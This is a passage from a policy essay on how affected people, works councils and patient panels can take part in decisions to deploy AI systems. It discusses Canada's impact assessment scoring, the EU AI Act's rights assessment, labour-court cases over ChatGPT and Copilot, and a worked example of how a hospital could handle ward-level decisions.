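Suppose a department wants software to decide claims for a disability benefit. The assessment gives 12 risk points for the project, 8 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 5 for the type of decision, 33 for impact and 28 for data. The total is 95, or 56% of 169, which puts the software at Level III. The department also has 54 points for safeguards such as audit trails and privacy protection. If it consults nobody, its safeguard score stays at 54, or 70% of the maximum, and it gets no deduction.

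Now suppose it consults claimants and earns 8 of the 10 points for consultation, bringing its total to 62, just over 80%. The deduction reduces its risk score from 95 to 80.75, or 48% of 169, and the software drops to Level II. A person no longer has to make the final decision on each claim, even if claimants asked for this during the consultation.

A department with better documentation could reach 62 points without consulting anyone, because the other safeguards are worth up to 67.

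### Points for asking

The department must state on the form whether it consulted the clients the system will affect most, and those it will affect adversely. It may answer no, but must explain why. It must also tick the subjects on which people raised significant concerns, describe how it managed those concerns and explain what it did with the feedback, according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

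A consultation probably earns the same points whatever people say in it. The Government of Canada published the code for a prototype of the tool, which assigns points to answers that officials select from a list but not to written explanations. If one department hears that claimants like its software and another hears that they want it scrapped, both can truthfully answer that they consulted the people most affected. The ticked concerns could in principle carry points too, but it would be strange to give a department fewer points for honestly reporting criticism.

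It is sensible to award the same points whether or not the opinions are favourable, because departments would otherwise invite only people who agreed with them. The mistake is to treat the consultation as a safeguard in itself. Unlike an audit trail, which reduces a risk by existing, a meeting with claimants reduces a risk only if the department acts on what they say.

Departments complete the form twice, at the start of the design phase and again before production. They first state whether they *will* consult people, and later whether they *did*, so a researcher could compare the two versions to check whether departments followed through. The published assessments could also show how often departments consulted clients, how often they consulted only other officials, and whether they name any change that followed. Even a good description of a consultation would be the department's own account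 of what people told it.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Any deployer will also have to complete one before using AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A city that wanted to build another system like Smart Check would probably need an assessment, but an ordinary private employer or landlord would not.

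The deployer describes how, when and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect and how it might harm them. It also describes how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how to handle complaints. It must then send the results to a national authority but does not need the authority's approval, unlike the Brooklyn landlord, who had to wait for approval from the state housing agency.

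Article 27 of the EU AI Act (2024) does not require deployers to ask affected people for their views. A recital, an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own, mentions that deployers "could involve" representatives of the groups likely to be affected. So a bank could list low-income migrants as a group at risk without speaking to any of them.

CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, objects to this in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025). It wants affected people to take part from the design or purchase stage and to be able to halt a deployment. The paper distinguishes how much authority people have from who holds it and when they can use it. This is useful because a deployer can offer one without the others. For example, a panel of borrowers may be representative but have no influence if the bank consults it only after signing a contract.

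A right to halt would be harder to organise for a bank's loan applicants than for a factory's employees, who can elect a works council. The applicants may have nothing in common except having applied. Consumer groups could represent them, but would have to balance the interests of people whom the model wrongly rejects against those of people who get a cheaper loan because of it. The preprint *Proposing PaFRIA* offers an alternative, a participatory version of the assessment that deployers could use voluntarily.

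Since the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, a deployer that has already completed a data protection impact assessment may copy or refer to the relevant parts of it in its rights assessment. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a group of civil-society organisations welcomes the decision to keep the rights assessment but fears that deployers will use the change as a shortcut. The group points out that data protection assessments tend to focus on security, and that an AI system can harm people in ways that have little to do with personal data.

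The EU's older data protection rule, however, is slightly stronger on participation. The General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to seek the views of the people whose data it uses, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". The organisation has wide discretion to decide that this is not appropriate, but it must at least consider the question.

### When the EU rule applies

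Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027. That law took effect six days before the original date, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) justifies the postponement by citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

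Systems already on the market by then get more time. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply. For other deployers, the rules will apply to an existing system only if its design changes significantly. A bank that keeps using a credit model first sold in 2026 may therefore never have to assess it. EDRi warns that this gives companies a reason to release systems before the deadline.

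The delay also means there are no results to judge. It gives the EU's AI Office, which has to write the questionnaire for these assessments, time to include questions about who was consulted and what they wanted. But the law does not contain a right to refuse, and a questionnaire can hardly create one.

### Two American memoranda

For about a year, American federal agencies had a clearer duty to involve affected people than European deployers will have. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued a memorandum on AI that could affect people's rights or safety. For AI that affected rights, agencies had to consult affected communities and use their feedback in decisions. If the feedback convinced an agency that a use of AI would do more harm than good, the agency was not supposed to go ahead with it.

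In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with one that covers "high-impact" AI and refers to feedback from end users and the public instead of from affected communities. That could make a large difference to a tool like Allegheny's, whose end users are the hotline staff. An agency could collect feedback from the staff without speaking to a parent, although parents are also members of the public. Neither memorandum applied to Allegheny's own decisions, since a county is not a federal agency. Both left the final judgement to the agency that wanted to use the AI.

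### Testing the legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena attribute such results to the legibility trap, in which an agency's records have no place for a demand not to deploy. They studied eight documents on Allegheny, seven on Detroit's facial recognition and seven on Oakland's surveillance ordinance. They looked for five things in each document and illustrate these with the county's sentence about its six meetings.

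| Category | What they looked for | What they found in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Whether people appear in their own words, in paraphrase, as a number or not at all | The county speaks; no family does |
| Input | How the document describes people's contribution | As a "priority" and a number of meetings |
| Decision | How the agency justifies its decision | No reason given here; elsewhere, accuracy |
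| Position | Where people's views appear | Prominently, but without any content |
| Absence | What people said elsewhere that the document omits | What anyone said at the meetings |

Pandey developed the categories in detail on ten documents and applied them to the other twelve. Saxena coded all 22 independently, and they settled their differences by discussion. They did not calculate how often they agreed, which they defend as normal for interpretive research. That is reasonable for a close reading of one sentence, but less reassuring for claims about what the documents omit. Many of their disagreements were about whether a document had recorded something or left it out, and their argument depends on that distinction.

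The evidence for the Allegheny case is also weaker than it looks, because showing that a record omits something requires another source for what people said. Pandey and Saxena say they included a document from a community group for each case, but their list contains none for Allegheny. They rely on workshops that Brown's team held about two years after the tool went into use. The workshops show that families elsewhere or later objected to the treatment of poverty, but not that anyone raised this objection at the county's meetings and the county left it out of the record.

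In Detroit, the demand was recorded. The document on the 2020 council vote, a local radio report, quotes Tawana Petty's objection to police using the technology on Black residents. Council members heard the opposition to renewing the contract but voted to renew it. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council turned a criticism of racial surveillance into one preference among others. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that most members disagreed with Petty or gave more weight to victims of crime. Amsterdam's Participation Council also demanded in writing that the city stop, and the city continued. Better records would not have changed either decision unless somebody else had used them.

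Canada's form, which Pandey and Saxena did not study, supports their argument better. Its list of concerns includes fairness, privacy, surveillance and accuracy, but an objection to having the system at all would have to go under "other". Another question is about what would happen if the department did not deploy the system. All the listed answers describe bad outcomes, in which the service would be impossible, slow, expensive, worse or below target. Officials can write in a different answer, and another question covers whether they considered an alternative without automation. They can therefore record a demand to stop, but the form gives them little help in doing so.

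Documents alone cannot show what officials heard or did. Vaithianathan's part in the 2018 workshops shows that people close to a system can know more about families' views than the official file contains. The county may never have heard the objection about poverty, may have heard and rejected it, or may have changed something without writing down why. To find out which happened, a researcher would need attendance lists and recordings of the meetings, and interviews with both the officials and the parents. The argument would be much stronger if parents had asked the county not to use the tool and the county's summaries had called this "feedback on data".

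Pandey and Saxena recommend that agencies publish any demands that a system not be deployed. Canada could do this by adding one question to its impact assessment form: "Did anyone you consulted ask you not to use this system, and why are you going ahead?" The department would still write the answer, but claimants could compare it with what they had said, and a journalist or judge could find their objection without searching under "other".

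## General-purpose models used in many settings

Officials who fill in Canada's impact assessment form describe one system with one purpose before they put it into production. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, do not fit this procedure well. On a hospital ward, the same chatbot could translate a leaflet, summarise a patient's notes and draft a warning letter to a nurse. The hospital may never have decided to buy it, because the vendor added it to existing office software or because staff opened their own accounts. An update may also add functions after everybody has agreed on the old ones.

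When a general-purpose model is used in many settings, it can be hard to find a deployment decision for affected people to take part in. Works councils in Hamburg and Paris tried to have a say over a general-purpose chatbot and lost in court, for different reasons.

### ChatGPT on private accounts in Hamburg

The employer in the Hamburg case was a global manufacturer of medical technology, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024). It published guidelines on its intranet that allowed employees to use ChatGPT and similar tools at work, but only in a web browser and with private accounts opened at their own expense. The group works council, which represents employees across companies with the same owner, asked the employer to block ChatGPT. When the employer refused, the council applied to the labour court for an interim order.

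The court rejected the application on 16 January 2024 after considering each of the council's rights, according to Schulke and Papke in *Germany*. German employers need the council's agreement for technology that can monitor staff, but this employer had not installed ChatGPT, did not provide company accounts and could not view private ones. Browser records might reveal who had used the site, but the employer and the council already had an agreement on browsers. The court also held that the guidelines concerned how people did their work, which the employer may decide alone, and it saw no concrete risk to health.

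The employer still had a duty to inform the council about its plans for AI and discuss them. But the court pointed out that a breach of this duty would not entitle the council to an order against the use of ChatGPT. A French judge, by contrast, can suspend a tool because the employer skipped a consultation.

ChatGPT can also affect people in ways unrelated to monitoring. Employees who don't want to pay for an account may look slow beside colleagues who do, and customers' details typed into a private account go to an outside company. In *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils*, Keßenich advises employers to allow only company accounts because private ones may leak confidential information. But a company account could let the employer monitor its use, so the employer would probably need the works council's agreement. An employer that mainly wanted to avoid the council would therefore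 choose private accounts, which protect confidential data least.

This was an interim decision by one labour court, and Schulke and Papke note that other courts may disagree. The Hamburg council at least had written guidelines to challenge, but if an employer says nothing and staff use ChatGPT anyway, nobody has made a deployment decision.

### Copilot at a French charity

In the Paris case, the employer was AFM, a French charity for people with muscle diseases. In July 2025, Microsoft added its chatbot, Copilot Chat, to the Microsoft 365 licences that AFM's staff and volunteers already used for email and documents. AFM planned a four-month trial for employees who wanted to take part, and scheduled a consultation on it with the head-office works council for 9 September. At that meeting, the council appointed an outside firm to examine the project. AFM asked a court to cancel the appointment,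 and the court did so on 10 February 2026, according to *Lettre Social* (2026), a newsletter from Numeum, a digital-industry association.

The council had relied on its right to appoint an expert when an employer plans an important project that changes working conditions or affects health. It therefore had to prove that the project was important. It argued that employees could hand over part of their work and would have to fill the time saved with more demanding tasks. It also argued that AFM's training programme showed the project's importance. The programme offered ten one-hour sessions, followed by two months of informal meetings over coffee.

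The court found the alleged effects too general. Employees could choose whether to use Copilot, the trial was temporary, and AFM had neither tied the tool to particular tasks or jobs nor decided what to do after it ended. The court added that higher productivity is not in itself a risk to health.

CMS interprets the ruling to mean that AFM did not have to consult the council at all. That goes further than the order, which only cancelled the expert's appointment. AFM had itself scheduled a consultation. CMS also argues that the council would have lost if it had relied on its right to be consulted about new technologies, because that right depends on foreseeable effects on work or employees. This argument is weaker since the 2026 Paris appeal ruling, which treated a technology as new if it was new to the company.

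AFM had some reason to resist, since the council had voted for six expert reports in 15 months. But part of the court's reasoning fits general-purpose models poorly. The judge counted it in AFM's favour that Copilot was not meant for specific tasks or jobs. Although that would suggest a limited effect for most software, a chatbot with no specific purpose could change nearly every job, and nobody can yet say how. The council had to describe these effects before it could get an expert to investigate them.

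The trial's time limit is the main protection for AFM's employees. CMS accepts that a council could legitimately demand consultation if a trial went on so long that the council risked being presented with a finished decision. Four months is long enough for people to get used to drafting every report with Copilot, but a trial also produces evidence of real effects, which the council could use at the next stage.

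### Minutes that record who said what

A single Copilot licence includes functions that affect staff very differently. In Microsoft Teams, Copilot can write the minutes of a meeting. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* points out that these minutes can reveal who said what, even to people who were not there. This makes it possible to monitor behaviour, so a German employer needs the works council's agreement to use this function, even if it needed no agreement to let staff use ChatGPT on private accounts.

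If ten nurses meet to discuss a medication error and one says the night shift never has enough staff, a colleague taking notes by hand might write "staffing was discussed". Automatically generated minutes could include the remark with the nurse's name, and a manager could search for it a year later.

CMS suggests terms that many companies have already agreed for recording Teams meetings. Under these terms, participants know beforehand and can object. The terms are easy to adopt, but the nurse with the most reason to object may not want to do so in front of a manager. The works council could instead ask for minutes that list only decisions, without names.

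Named minutes might also have changed the result in Paris. If AFM had planned to use them in appraisals, the council could have pointed to a specific effect, as CS Group's council did with skills data. The French focus on effects, which CMS describes, is a sensible test for updates too, but it can only be applied if somebody notices the update. If a works council approves an assistant in January and the vendor adds automatic minutes in March, the person who switches them on may not realize that the council would want to know.

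### The participatory ceiling

Works councils and patient panels consider a model at the organisation that uses it. If the public could influence the model at the company that builds it, every ward and office using it would benefit, which would save a great deal of effort. Suresh and colleagues reviewed attempts to do this up to early 2024 and found that participants mostly gave opinions or discussed particular design choices, while developers kept the power to decide. In the most common method, paid workers compare two answers from a model and the developer uses their ratings to train it, but the workers cannot choose the aims of the training.

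Suresh and colleagues conclude that there is a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected people can shape a model intended for almost any use. One of their two reasons is that a few companies control the data and computing power, answer to shareholders, and generally don't accept liability for what others do with their products. Such a company has little to gain from sharing decisions with a group that may criticise it in public.

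The other reason is that people know most about their own surroundings, while a general-purpose model has to work in many settings. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of a tutoring program in their own classroom. If a developer asks the same teacher whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions, the teacher has to imagine situations that may never arise.

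The second reason is more fundamental. Laws could change a company's incentives, for instance by making it liable for harm, and a government could build its own model, but a publicly owned model would still have to serve thousands of hospitals that wanted different things from it. Publishing the model would not solve this either, because only a few institutions have the resources to develop and run one. However, Suresh and colleagues chose their examples to cover different kinds of participation, so their review is better evidence of what developers had tried than of the most they could do.

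### Medical transcription in three layers

Suresh and colleagues propose more participation closer to the point of use. They divide the work into three layers. The foundation is the general model, the subfloor is what a whole field such as health care builds on it, and the surface is the tool one organisation uses for one task. One of their hypothetical cases is AI note-taking in medical consultations.

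In the foundation layer, a company trains a general model. The company has to provide the basic functions and respond to problems that people in the other layers report, but it can't know which mistakes would matter most in a particular maternity clinic.

On the subfloor, patient organisations collect recordings from their communities and pool them. An organisation in a mainly Black community contributes speech in African American Language, names Black maternal health as a major risk, and involves Black midwives in deciding which harms to check for. An organisation of Asian-American immigrants contributes speech with other accents and idioms, and names mental health as a major risk. The pooled recordings are used to adapt a shared speech-recognition model and to check it repeatedly for both risks.

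At the level of a single clinic, the people there decide whether they want the tool. If they do, they test it on their own patients and set local rules. Patients can refuse to have the tool in the room, and both patients and doctors can check its summaries before they go into the record.

Clinics that use the same AI tool can better measure its errors on small groups of patients by pooling their tests. Suppose the tool listens to consultations, and 2% of patients speak a certain dialect. A clinic that tests the tool on 100 consultations will get about two in that dialect, which is far too few to measure an error rate. Fifty clinics that pool tests of this size will get about 100. Each clinic's own panel can then concentrate on questions that only it can answer, such as whether its patients would still talk openly with a microphone in the room.

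The proposal also has weaknesses, several of which Suresh and colleagues acknowledge. Patient organisations would take on a lot of work, some of it improving a product that someone else sells. If a wrong dose got into a record, the model's developer, the patient organisations and the clinic could each blame the others. A subfloor with a very broad remit could become almost as remote from a ward as the developer is.

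Suresh and colleagues also want the people closest to a setting to control whether and how an organisation uses a model there, but the three layers don't give them that power. To refuse a model, a clinic's patients, for example, would need a legal right to do so or managers who chose to respect their decision.

### Public input into model behaviour

In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to involve the public in designing a model. In its Collective Constitutional AI project, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults voted on principles for a chatbot and could propose their own. Anthropic put the principles with wide support into a "constitution", a list of instructions that it used to train the model.

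Participants could not decide what other data went into the model, whether Anthropic released it, or who could use it and for what. Suresh and colleagues add that nobody could guarantee or easily trace how a vote affected the model's answers, because the training process between the two was complicated.

Anthropic's developers also chose to leave out principles that divided people, such as those on whether a model should put individual or collective good first. This is understandable if everybody has to share one list, but local disputes are often about these questions. On a psychiatric ward, for instance, staff may want to monitor a patient to keep others safe, while the patient wants privacy.

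OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme paid outside teams to develop ways of collecting public views. The teams tried online votes, deliberation in chat rooms, interviews and focus groups, and some used language models to run the discussions or summarise the results. According to Suresh and colleagues, many of these projects gave no explicit guidance on how to use the results. OpenAI used public opinion more directly in August 2025, when it compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It revised some passages, but it still chose which disagreements to act on.

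These programmes count at best as a changed design on the outcome scale, and they concern a different decision from the one a ward or office faces. Even if the public persuaded a company to make its model polite and honest, the model could still write accurate minutes of who complained about the night shift. The people at that meeting should decide whether the hospital uses the model there, and a sample of 1,000 Americans probably includes none of them.

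Asking local people doesn't remove disagreement. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project with community organisations in Montréal that tuned an image generator to local preferences about public space. In 2,100 comparisons after the tuning, people preferred the tuned model's images 33.3% of the time, preferred the alternative 14.3% of the time, and were neutral 52.4% of the time. When people had a preference, they chose the tuned model's images more than twice as often as the alternative, but a city that reported only this result would hide that people were neutral in most comparisons. They may have been neutral because their answer would depend on circumstances, or because a picture doesn't show enough to judge.

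Anthropic dropped the principles that divided people, but Mushkani proposes that cities keep such principles in a public register, separate from the qualities that a city can reasonably measure. Standing groups of residents would update the register and could recommend that the city pause or revise a system. This comes closer to giving residents a say over use, though a recommendation is weaker than a right to refuse.

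### Framework agreements and their triggers

German employers and works councils already handle large numbers of tools by agreeing once on general rules and specifying which events require a new negotiation. *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (Ranft and Wannöffel, 2026) reports that in 2025, 37% of the companies in Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey had an IT agreement that also covered AI, up from 25% a year earlier.

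Ranft and Wannöffel provide a model agreement, which they developed with one company and then tried at two others. It sets up an AI commission with two members from management, two from the works council, and the company's data protection officer. A new AI application goes through five steps:

1. Before acquiring it, the employer describes in writing what will change, which employees it will affect, and the opportunities and risks.
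2. The commission checks which of four risk categories the application belongs to, from no risk to unacceptable.
3. If there is no risk, the commission records this and takes no further steps.
4. For riskier applications, the two sides can agree on a pilot of up to three months and extend it once by up to three more.
5. Management and the works council decide whether the general rules are enough or the application needs its own agreement. They must examine this especially carefully if the risk is high.

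The commission only gives recommendations, and the works council keeps its legal rights. If a vote is tied twice, the matter goes back to management and the council. With five members, a tie is possible only if a member abstains or is absent, so the data protection officer may often have the deciding vote.

Deutsche Telekom has a similar joint board, which meets every four weeks and can approve or reject an AI system. The existing IT agreement usually applies unchanged at the lowest risk level, but from the second level up, the two sides typically renegotiate parts of it. The group works council relies mainly on this dialogue and treats its legal right to refuse as a fallback. A hospital's patient panel could copy the board and the risk levels, but it would not have that legal right.

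Risk categories work badly if a company attaches them to products. In the EU's AI Act, ordinary chatbots fall into a low category and tools for selecting staff into a high one. A supervisor who pastes ten CVs into a chatbot and asks for a ranking has moved from one to the other without buying anything. It is therefore better to choose triggers that describe a change in use. For example, a company might have to notify the works council when:

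- an assistant gets access to a new kind of data
- it starts to record identifiable people
- a manager uses its output to judge somebody
- a use spreads from one team to hundreds of employees.

Ranft and Wannöffel single out this last kind of growth as an additional risk to jobs.

Updates are another weak point. In the model agreement, the paperwork starts when the employer plans to acquire an application, so a vendor could add a function to an existing licence without triggering the paperwork, as might have happened with Copilot Chat at AFM. The agreement obliges the employer to make vendors document every modification and update, but somebody still has to read the documentation and recognise what matters to staff.

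CMS suggests starting with a temporary agreement. The works council would tolerate an AI tool for a fixed period while a group of experts monitored it or the council carried out audits, and the two sides would then negotiate permanent rules. This gives the council better evidence than a vendor's presentation. But staff may depend on the tool by the time those negotiations begin, so the council would do well to insist that its permission expire if the talks fail.

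### Sector bodies and shared reviews

Some problems become visible only across many workplaces or customers. Suresh and colleagues give the example of card fraud detection, for which financial firms are exploring language models. A customer whose payment is declined sees only that one case. An industry-wide hotline, combined with test payments by people from at-risk groups, might reveal that declined payments are concentrated among recent immigrants. Working groups of advocates and people with direct experience would then write guidance through an existing industry body, the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council. Banks could decide whether to follow the guidance, so affected people could give early warning of problems but would have no right to refuse the system.

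A sector body can also put more pressure on a developer than one organisation can. In another imagined case, a media union negotiates with AI companies over the use of journalists' work because individual writers have too little leverage. Several hundred hospitals that buy software together might persuade Microsoft to ship Copilot with named minutes switched off, which one hospital can hardly do alone.

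Sector bodies could also review each common use of a model once and let local groups adopt or reject the result. A hospital in Leeds and another in Bristol don't both need to find out how often an assistant mistranslates a leaflet into Polish. But they might reasonably disagree about how many mistakes are acceptable if only one has an interpreter on call.

Predicting what people would say would take even fewer resources. In another part of the Montréal project, Mushkani reports, 12 people rated 120 street images for qualities such as accessibility and inclusivity. A model trained on ratings of this kind estimated scores for 45,000 images, with separate results for six self-identified groups. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on test images. But with only 12 raters, the scores for some groups may be based on very few people's ratings.

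Mushkani presents the resulting map as a planning aid with documented limits. A hospital could treat a ward's predicted answer as evidence, as with predictions of what a person with dementia would want, but it would still have to ask the people on the ward.

### Twenty uses in thirty wards

Suppose a hospital with 30 wards has a general-purpose assistant in its office software, and staff have found 20 uses for it, from translating leaflets to transcribing consultations. Each ward has a group of 12 patients, relatives and staff. If every group decided on every use, the hospital would need 20 × 30 = 600 decisions. At half a day per decision, each group would meet for ten days, and the 360 members would together give up 3,600 days. If updates changed five uses each quarter, the groups would have another 600 decisions within a year.

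The hospital could reduce this number in several ways:

- **Risk tiers:** Assume that 12 uses carry a low risk, six a medium risk and two a high risk. One decision covers all the low-risk uses, the hospital decides once on each medium-risk use, and every ward decides on the two high-risk ones. That makes 1 + 6 + (2 × 30) = 67 decisions.
- **Framework agreement:** Assume one general agreement, a short check of each use, and four uses that set off a trigger and need their own agreement. That makes 1 + 20 + 4 = 25.
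- **Shared reviews:** Assume that a regional body reviews all 20 uses, and a ward adopts each result unless its group objects. If groups object in 5% of the 600 cases, the hospital has 30 local decisions to make.

| Scheme | Decisions in the first year | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Each ward decides on each use | 600 | So much time that many groups would stop reading the papers |
| One decision on the whole assistant | 1 | The chance to accept translation but refuse transcription |
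| One decision on each use | 20 | Differences between wards |
| Risk tiers | 67, after sorting the uses | Separate discussion of the 12 low-risk uses |
| Framework agreement | 25 | The wards' own say, and any say over changes that nobody reports |
| Shared reviews | 30 | Control over what the reviewers test; silence counts as agreement |

When a hospital uses a general-purpose model to summarise nursing notes, the risks differ by ward. On an orthopaedic ward, the notes are mostly about pain, wounds and exercises, and a summary saves the next shift some reading. On a psychiatric ward, they may include a patient's fear that her brother is poisoning her, which a careless summary could present as fact. If all the hospital's wards voted on this use, the psychiatric ward might be outvoted 29 to one.

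Risk tiers would protect the psychiatric ward only if the people sorting the uses thought of that ward. Otherwise they would probably put summaries in the low-risk tier, because summaries are harmless almost everywhere else. A framework agreement would catch the problem if it had a trigger for sensitive information about third parties. But if the hospital copied the German model, only managers and staff would sit on the commission, and nobody would represent the patient or her brother.

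With shared reviews, the psychiatric ward could reject the summaries, provided its group noticed the problem in time. Shared reviews are also cheap, because 50 hospitals could split the cost of 20 reviews. However, a mistake in a shared review would affect all 50 hospitals. For example, if the reviewers tested summaries only on orthopaedic notes, their findings would mislead every hospital's psychiatric ward.

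The hospital could combine these methods by using the regional body's test results, checking all 20 uses under one framework agreement, and leaving the two high-risk uses to the wards. This would take 1 + 20 + 60 = 81 decisions, and each ward's group would meet for one day instead of ten. The hospital could also let any ward switch off any of the other 18 uses, whatever the other wards wanted. This right would protect the psychiatric ward even if nobody elsewhere had foreseen its problem. But it would cover only the hospital's own software, so a nurse could still paste the notes into a chatbot on a private account.
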